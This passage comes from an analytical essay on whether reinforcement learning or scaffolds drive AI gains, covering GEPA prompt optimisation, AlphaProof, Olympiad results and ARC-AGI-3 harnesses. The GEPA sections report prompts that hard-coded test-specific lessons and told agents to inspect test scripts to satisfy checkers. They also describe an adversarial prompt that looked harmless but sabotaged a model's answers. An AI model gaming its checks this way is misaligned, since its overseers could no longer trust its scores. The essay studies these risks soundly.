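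The experiment shows that a model's range can grow, but not that rewards alone made it grow. The teacher's solutions gave the model outside material, as a stronger model's solutions did in the earlier test, and the comparison with ordinary training doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the rewards. The starting scores also look low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2025 problems on its first try, whereas Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, measured 27% for a model of the same name, perhaps with a different prompt or a higher limit on reasoning length.

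Ordinary training did not always narrow the range either. In the same results, Llama fell from 73.6% to 55.4% at 256 tries on one test, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on another. Cai and colleagues also cite Liu, Diao and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model solves. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through their text training. Scores at 1 and 32 tries both rose, and performance on six tests outside mathematics stayed about the same. However, 32 tries may be too few to show a crossover that appears only after hundreds of tries.

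A small repeat experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) did find a crossover. Training raised Qwen3-14B's single-try score by 2.1 points but lowered its score at 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test with 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem. Because such differences are so small, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) proposes a statistical test that compares the two curves as a whole. It interprets a crossover as success shifting from some problems to others, and finds no absolute ceiling in the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar account in mathematical terms, in which training changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Depending on the conditions, this can increase or reduce the number of problems the model solves in a fixed number of tries.

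The safest reading is that outcome training reliably improves a model's first attempt, while its effect on the model's range depends on the method and the problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake the base model everywhere. Their largest model had 32 billion weights, so their results are a weak guide to what the biggest companies get from far larger training runs.

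### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

Sampling more answers is a crude use of a scaffold. A developer can also improve the prompts, the written instructions that the scaffold sends to the model. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in July 2025, automates this. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a simple prompt for each part of the scaffold and sets aside some problems as a validation set. GEPA scores the starting prompts on that set.
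2. GEPA chooses an existing version to improve. It notes which versions did best on each validation problem and discards any that another version beats overall. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more problems.
3. It runs the chosen version on a few training problems and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
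4. A language model reads the record, looks for the cause of the failures and writes a new prompt for one part of the scaffold.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few problems. If the score improves, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it drops the version.
6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

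One scaffold in the study answered questions that required two searches. Its original prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. GEPA's version was a page long and included instructions to look for what the first search had missed. In the prompt's example, the first result has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

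GEPA can learn from few trials because it uses more information from each one. When a program fails, GRPO uses only the reward of 0, while GEPA can also use the error message, which may identify the line that failed. The random choice in step 2 also helps. When the researchers always chose the highest-scoring version to improve instead, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, because the search kept refining one idea.

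In the current version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 trials on every task, where a trial is one scored run of the system.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
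| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA did best on tasks with conventions that a prompt could explain. GRPO beat it by six points on AIME, the hardest mathematics test. GEPA used most of its trials to compare versions in step 5, and needed only 79 to 737 training trials to reach its best results.

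The comparison may favour GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects with GRPO often use up to hundreds of thousands of trials, so 24,000 may have been too few for GRPO. GEPA's trial count also leaves out calls to the model that writes the prompts. Both methods started from a model that its developers had already trained well beyond text prediction, and Agrawal and colleagues credit part of GEPA's success to recent models being better at following instructions and criticising their own work. A model trained only to predict text might gain much less from GEPA's prompts.

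A better prompt doesn't remove the reason to train the weights, because a developer can do both. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates prompt optimisation (GEPA) with weight training (GRPO). *P^2O* (2026) also optimises both together, and reports scores 21.5 points higher than GRPO alone on AIME 2024 and 11 points higher on AIME 2025. If the gains add up like this, a company with an excellent scaffold can still get ahead of its rivals by adding outcome training.

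### Later tests of GEPA

A prompt optimised on a set of tasks may score well on them without improving the agent's general skill. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested this in July 2026 in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They first used GEPA to optimise the prompt on 12 hard tasks, then added 10 new ones.

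On the 12 original tasks, GEPA raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks, the optimised agent scored 54.5%, slightly below the 56.8% it scored with its original prompt. This works out to a fall from 50% to 35% on the 10 new tasks. After a second round of optimisation that included the new tasks, the agent scored 72.7% on all 22.

The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. It contained lessons labelled with the names of particular tasks, exact file paths and error messages. For a web server setup task, it included advice to read the test script first and the location where the test would look for a file. This advice was useful for little beyond passing that test.

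The differences in score are small. With two attempts per task, the first gain was two extra successes in 24 attempts, and the drop below the original agent on the full set was one success in 44. Wang and colleagues also work for RELAI, a company whose optimiser was among the methods they compared and scored highest at every stage. The text of the prompt is better evidence of hard-coding than the scores are.

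Hard-coding isn't inevitable. *P^2O* argues that GEPA found real strategies in its experiments, because the prompt-writing model saw fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard problems and a new prompt had to improve results on problems that model hadn't seen. A few hundred memorised answers could hardly explain gains on a later competition. Many mathematics problems share methods, whereas the 12 Terminal-Bench tasks had little in common.

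Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, repeated the method in October 2026 on two models they ran on their own machines, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 competition problems that GEPA had not seen, its prompts raised DeepSeek's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 HotpotQA questions, DeepSeek's score fell by a small amount that could be chance, and GEPA found no better prompt for Qwen than the one-line prompt it started with.

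The HotpotQA result doesn't directly contradict the original paper. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for the documents, while Giummarra and colleagues gave them to their models, which already scored over 81% with the simplest prompt and so had less room to improve. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) found similarly small gains, of 1.5 and 2.8 points, when it used GEPA to improve prompts that people had already written with care.

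Part of DeepSeek's gain in mathematics came from formatting. The new prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer, in the exact form the marking program required, so some answers that would have been marked wrong for their format were marked correct. This change would not help a user who could already understand those answers.

Giummarra and colleagues also estimate how much a score can rise by luck when an optimiser keeps the best of several prompts. If the difference between two prompts' scores varies across problems with standard deviation σ, the best of k equally good prompts will appear to gain roughly (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k) on n validation problems. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives about 3.8 points. GEPA's gain on the validation set was only 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions. The formula is approximate because it treats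 the prompts as independent, although each is a revision of an earlier one.

### Whether choosing prompts by score is outcome training

Outcome training in the strict sense changes a model's weights through reinforcement learning, while GEPA changes only its prompts. But Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA and the reinforcement learning method GRPO with one formula, in which the aim is to find the prompts and weights that give the highest expected score. GEPA would probably count as reinforcement learning under Silver and Sutton's broad definition, which allows a system to adapt by any means.

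The search can also produce the same faults. If a developer scores the travel system's prompts by confirmed bookings, the highest-scoring prompt may instruct the model to take any room at all, a habit that kind C could pick up in training. An engineer who tries three prompts by hand and keeps the best is also selecting by score, on a smaller scale, so a rule against all such selection would exclude almost every useful scaffold.

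Where the search stores its results still matters for safety. Wang and colleagues found the hard-coded lessons just by reading the prompt. A developer can delete a bad line or restore the previous prompt, and can use the same predictor in another scaffold without the lesson.

However, someone can read a prompt without knowing what it will do. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking instructions that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt still described the task correctly but included remarks about honey, the Nile and the way dolphins sleep. An auditor would probably have called it odd but safe, yet it reduced GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

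A general lesson can be as worrying as a hard-coded one. RELAI's optimiser produced instructions that named no tasks and transferred well to new ones. One instruction was to look for test scripts and work out what a checker would be likely to examine. This is sensible when the test matches what the user wants, but it also steers the system towards satisfying whoever is checking. A reviewer looking only for memorised answers would approve the instruction.

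The effect of GEPA also depends on what the score measures. If GEPA selects prompts for accurate answers to questions whose answers are already fixed, such as whether it rained in Lisbon on a certain day, the system cannot change those answers, and the whole arrangement remains close to a predictor. Selecting for confirmed bookings or working web servers instead favours instructions that bring about a state of the world. Kind B was never goal-free as a whole, but its goals are meant to stay outside the weights, where people can inspect them. GEPA preserves this only if the core model was already a plain predictor.

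None of the later tests met that condition. GPT-5.5 is a commercial model of kind C, and the two models in the October study were built for reasoning. The prompts were also written by AI models, GPT-5.5 in Wang and colleagues' study and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Giummarra and colleagues', so any habits those models got from outcome training could have passed into the prompts too.

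## Mathematics: AlphaProof and the language models that followed

Learning from reward requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Formal mathematics has an unusually good one, a program that checks every step of a proof, so agents that learn from experience should do especially well there. Silver and Sutton's main evidence, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, comes from this field. They write that it was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it eclipsed methods centred on human data. A year after that medal, language models working in ordinary English scored higher than AlphaProof had.

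The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, who get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and a correct answer earns full marks only with a complete proof.

### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Suppose it has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It starts from *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, and its goal is to find a whole number *k* such that *a* + *b* = 2*k*. If it proposes *k* = *m* + *n*, the goal becomes 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), and one step of routine algebra finishes the proof. If it proposes *k* = *mn*, no further step can prove the resulting goal, and it has to go back.

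People have written few proofs in Lean, so the developers needed another source of practice problems. They trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and had it translate about a million of them, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia (2025), summarising the later research article in *Nature*, reports 80 million formal statements, which would be about 80 for each original problem. A poor translation does little harm in training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them and so can still learn from a statement that was made false in translation.

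In AlphaProof, a pre-trained language model suggests proof steps and a search algorithm explores them. If there were ten plausible steps at every point, a 20-step proof would be one path among 10²⁰, so the search depends heavily on good suggestions. AlphaProof improves the suggestions with the learning method of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, the algorithm uses that proof to train the language model, which can then solve harder problems and so produce more training data. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, about a thousand for each human proof it started with.

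AlphaProof kept training during the contest. If every attempt at a problem fails, it has no reward to learn from, so it generated variations of the problem and trained on the proofs it found for them until it could solve the original. A variation might be a special case, such as a claim about even numbers when the problem concerns all whole numbers.

AlphaProof was a system of kind C that behaved like kind D while it worked on the exam. This is much closer to Silver and Sutton's ideal than a chatbot with frozen weights, although its whole environment was a proof checker. But AlphaProof was also predictor-based, since its core was a pre-trained language model, and people had written the original problems. The human data it replaced with experience was mostly proofs.

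### The 2024 result

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, and 21 of those points were AlphaProof's.

The two programs did not work under contest conditions. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no marks. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the Olympiad's rules. According to Nature Asia, the developers acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

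Silver had been an adviser on AlphaProof, the project he cited. The result is good evidence that a system with an exact checker can find proofs beyond its human examples, but weaker evidence against methods based on human data, because those methods were improving quickly.

### Natural language in 2025

Google DeepMind switched to a language model for the 2025 Olympiad. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several solutions in parallel before answering, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the answers as they would a student's, but did not examine the system.

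The model had also received more outcome training. Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques, using data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. Google also gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions and included general hints about Olympiad problems in its instructions. Google has not published how much each of these added to the score.

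OpenAI announced the same score, on the same five problems, for an experimental model. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former medallists hired by OpenAI marked the proofs unofficially and had to agree on every mark.

The announcement shows how easily people confuse a language model with a pure predictor. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calling the model "a next-word prediction machine". That describes how the model writes, but Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and longer computation at the time of use. The model was therefore of kind C, and its success is weak evidence of what a system can do without outcome training.

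In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning had relied on rewards that were easy to verify. His team was encouraged by progress on tasks that are hard to verify, such as proofs that run to several pages. They avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. The team didn't explain how it scored attempts in training and gave few details of how several copies of the model worked in parallel.

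### Solving and checking with existing models

An outside experiment soon showed that commercial models could do nearly as well with a better scaffold. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 without changing their weights or giving them tools.

In their pipeline, a model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. Under a second prompt, the same model acts as a strict examiner that looks for faults but does not repair them. It sorts the faults into critical errors, which break the proof, and justification gaps, where the argument is incomplete. The model can then delete any reported faults it judges mistaken, revise the solution and send it back to the examiner. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults remain after repeated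 revision. The procedure can run many times on one problem.

| Model and contest | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 Olympiad | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok-4, 2025 Olympiad | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5, 2025 Olympiad | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 university contest | 57.7% | 94.5% |

With each model, the pipeline solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Five out of six is 83.3%, so the reported 85.7% (36 of 42 points) probably includes one point for partial progress on the sixth. The lower Olympiad scores come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and submit the one it selected as best.

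Part of the gain came from extra thinking time. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on its first draft. The review gave it another allowance of tokens to improve that draft, whereas 32 separate solutions are each written without using the others.

Repeated checking also helps. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of drafts are sound, and the examiner passes 95% of sound drafts and 30% of flawed ones. After one check, only about 14% of the accepted drafts are sound. If the five checks are independent, a flawed draft passes all of them about 0.2% of the time, and about 94% of the accepted drafts are sound. But the checks may not be independent, because the same model does them all and may miss the same mistake every time. If the examiner can never detect the fault in one flawed draft out of ten, fewer than 30% of the accepted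 drafts are sound, however many times it checks. Huang and Yang report that their examiner seldom missed a critical error, but they didn't measure how often it did.

On the sixth problem, the pipeline using Gemini produced an attempted proof that depended on a false assumption about how tiles can lie on a grid. OpenAI's experimental model instead responded that it had no answer.

The Olympiad comparison has some weaknesses. Huang and Yang offer their published proofs as evidence for their scores, whereas MathArena arranged the marking of the baselines. Huang and Yang's first successful runs with Gemini included hints to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another. They later solved both without hints, using more computation. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the problems, though this would have helped it with or without the pipeline. The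 university contest is a cleaner test because MathArena ran the published code itself and the contest took place after the code was released. The pipeline would have ranked third among 434 human participants, and Gemini alone 92nd.

For premise 3, the experiment shows that a scaffold can make up for a lack of specialised training. It doesn't show that a scaffold can replace outcome training, because these three models, like other major general-purpose models, had already undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning. The pipeline put a scaffold of the sort used in kind B around a core of kind C. Nobody has shown that a model trained only on text could write or check the proofs well enough to get the same result.

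### What the language models overtook

The language models overtook AlphaProof, a specialist system that had learned mostly from its own formal proofs. Broad training on human text let them read problems as the organisers set them and use methods that nobody had translated into Lean. The language models had also been through outcome training, so their success is not evidence against it.

Silver and Sutton had partly allowed for this, since their essay also counts a DeepSeek language model as a success for experience because its developers rewarded it for solving problems instead of showing it how. By that standard the 2025 results support them, but the results also count against the idea that self-generated data makes broad human data unimportant. In the argument about competition, the results are a win for kind C and provide no evidence that kind A can keep up.

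Even the comparison with AlphaProof is indirect, because the exams were different and Google did not announce a score for AlphaProof in 2025. When an interviewer suggested that informal checking might now match or surpass formal checking, Noam Brown of OpenAI disagreed. He expects general models to work alongside formal tools, as human mathematicians do. Google is still developing AlphaProof.

### From contests to new theorems

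By July 2026, the Olympiad was too easy to separate the best systems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote, each announced a perfect score of 42, which seven of the 666 human contestants also achieved. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) credited Xiaohongshu with being first. After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says that the rules forbade any human help, including choosing among several solutions, and that the contest's committee organised the marking.

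The companies published too little to compare their computing power or number of attempts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) lists four more perfect scores announced by the investor Deedy Das, including one each for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are less certain because, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), Das ran the test himself and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking.

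MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has disclosed more about its training. *MaxProof* describes reinforcement learning with a language model as the verifier, followed by an evolutionary search when the system is used. It reports scores above the human gold threshold on the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 American Olympiad. The method resembles Huang and Yang's cycle of solving, checking and revising, but MiniMax also trained the model's weights for it. Developers can thus add outcome training to a successful scaffold, as others have added it to optimised prompts.

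Contest problems have known solutions, so a perfect score doesn't show that a system can do research. Asharq Al-Awsat cited a July test on 25 unpublished research problems, where every model scored below 10%. Scores rose sharply on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

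The two percentages come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected version of June 2026 had 43 problems. Corrections alone could hardly explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many include formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

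Mathematicians have had almost no time to review the manuscripts. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check whether the statement means what the manuscript claims and whether the result is new or important. If many of the manuscripts pass that review, Silver and Sutton will have been right that AI can go well beyond the theorems in human data. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of that ability came from reward, because they can't study the model.

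### How far cheap checking carries over

Learning from reward suits mathematics because a computer can check proofs quickly and exactly, applying the same standard every time. If an expert had needed an hour to mark each of AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, marking them all would have taken about 50,000 years of full-time work. A failed proof also uses only computing time, so a system can fail millions of times without harming anyone.

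Exact checking also limits cheating. A person or a language model may reward a proof that merely looks convincing, but Lean accepts only steps that follow from its rules. Bengio's worry about instrumental goals would remain, but a system with the goal of finding proofs would have little to gain by misleading the checker.

OpenAI's work on hard-to-verify tasks suggests that exact checking isn't necessary. But a proof in ordinary language is still either valid or not, so developers can compare an imperfect examiner's judgments with those of experts and improve it. This is much harder for a business plan, because experts may disagree about it and its results may depend on luck.

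Nearby fields have seen similar gains. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 finals of the university contest and solved a problem that no human team solved. Programs can be checked by running tests, which are less reliable than Lean but just as fast. In physics, *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent got full marks on the written theory part of the 2025 Olympiad. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu said AI would need better robots for the experimental part.

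Long tasks are harder to learn from, even when the results can be checked exactly. Wei estimated that an Olympiad problem takes a strong student about 1.5 hours and a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours. Brown pointed out that if a model has to think for a month, developers need a month to test it. AlphaProof could learn from a hundred million proofs because each attempt was quick. An agent that runs a clinical trial or a factory may wait months for one result, and it can't repeat the attempt thousands of times under the same conditions.

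## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon

AlphaProof knew the rules of mathematics before it started, but the player of a game with no instructions has to press buttons, watch what changes and work out both the rules and the aim. By September 2026, a language model with frozen weights was playing games of this kind more efficiently than a typical person, even though they should favour agents that learn from their own experience, since human text should be of little help. In a small contest in 2025, programs that learned by trial had completed more levels than language models.

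### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, a set of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided copying existing games.

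In the game ls20, the player moves through a map to bring a symbol to another object. The player must first transform the symbol several times to make it match the object. Nobody tells the player any of this. The first level is meant as an easy lesson, and random key presses win it about once in 355 tries. For later levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

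Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that most people could solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

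Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. Suppose a system matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as they do on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. It earns (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels. Official runs stop when a system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A system that solved every level at that limit would score only 4%.

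### Learning by trial in 2025

Before the full release, ARC Prize held a 30-day contest with three public games for practice and three hidden ones for the final test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the entries. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those actions more often. In one public game, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

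The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, mapped the game states it had visited and dropped actions that changed nothing or led in circles. Whenever its score improved, it labelled the earlier states with their distance from that improvement. It then retrained a small network on these labels to rank its next moves. Both programs adjusted their weights while they played, which makes them small examples of kind D.

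| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Network that learns which actions have an effect | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of states and a network that ranks moves | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves limited by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
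| Fluxonian | Language model with a small special-purpose language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model that watches video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model (often crashed) | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

Fluxonian had the second-highest score but did not place second, because the contest ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). That rule favoured persistence over using fewer actions. Including actions on failed levels, StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per completed level and Fluxonian used about 2,400.

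Trial and error won in games where failed attempts carried no penalty, but a robot or a travel agent couldn't make 14,000 attempts at one step. ARC Prize also concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by random search, and it designed the later games to resist this. The contest tested only eight entries on the hidden games, so its results are weak evidence of how well a language model could have done with more work on its scaffold.

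### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When the full test opened in March 2026, the best language model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% under the scoring rules ARC Prize adopted in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The models often noticed what a key did without understanding the game. In cd82, where the player has to reproduce a picture with paint, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, an arcade game with a ball and bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives these examples and reports that both models often confused new games with old ones from their training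 data. In such cases, human text hurt the models' play by suggesting the wrong rules.

Scores rose quickly over the summer. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, about four times the previous record. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize's policy for these official runs was to give every model the same short prompt and no tools, so most of the rise probably came from the models. Comparisons between companies are less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's model already had.

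Practice on similar games may also have helped. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had been trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for them without being told it. A developer could likewise generate practice games for ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games would still be new to the model, but it might already have learned how to explore games of this type effectively.

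### The same model with a better memory

On the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize published a second result, 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, which is ARC Prize's word for a scaffold. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older part of long conversations, a process called compaction.

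ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each row compares the same model on the same hidden games, so the difference between the columns measures the scaffold's effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra in the adapter, with reasoning effort set to none, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. The Standard run probably cost more because a model that loses its reasoning has to repeat it.

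OpenAI had already seen this effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. With two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compaction, Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model had got past the first level in official runs. According to Noqta, without these settings Sol had a record of its moves but not of the idea it had been testing. Once the conversation passed roughly 175,000 characters, it also lost its earliest observations, which had taken many moves to collect. The settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

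The model still matters a lot. With similar memory features, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the hidden games, which are harder. TNW warns against a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, because the figures come from different harnesses.

A scaffold can also contain advice about the games, which would make the result much less informative. A team at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. François Chollet, who designed the test, distinguishes scaffolds made for ARC-AGI-3 from general settings that any customer can use. The two settings that helped Sol and Astra are general.

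### Learning in the context instead of the weights

Astra's weights are frozen when customers use it, so whatever it learned about a particular game had to be stored in its context. Its notes show part of this learning. They list objects, positions, rules and plans in a shorthand that Astra invented for each game. One entry was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1.

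Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. StochasticGoose needed hundreds of clicks to learn which parts of a screen responded. A small network usually needs many examples because each one changes its weights only slightly. A language model can read a single surprising result and use it on the next move. In these games, adapting in context worked well in place of changing the weights, and it took far less experience.

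If the $18,817 run covered all 55 games in the hidden set, each game cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, so people were still ahead at equal cost.

When Astra can run code, it can store what it learns in software. ARC Prize tested this in a different harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Silver and Sutton had hoped that agents would build world models of this kind, and Astra, a frozen model, wrote one in ordinary code during the game.

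Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, has changed its approach too. In June 2026 it won the first milestone prize of ARC Prize's public competition with The Duck, a scaffold around a small open language model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The model writes and runs Python code to examine the game and choose its moves, and the scaffold deletes the oldest messages when the context fills up. The team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. ARC Prize said the second- and third-placed entries also used open language models, but did not publish scores with the announcement. Final entries are due on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

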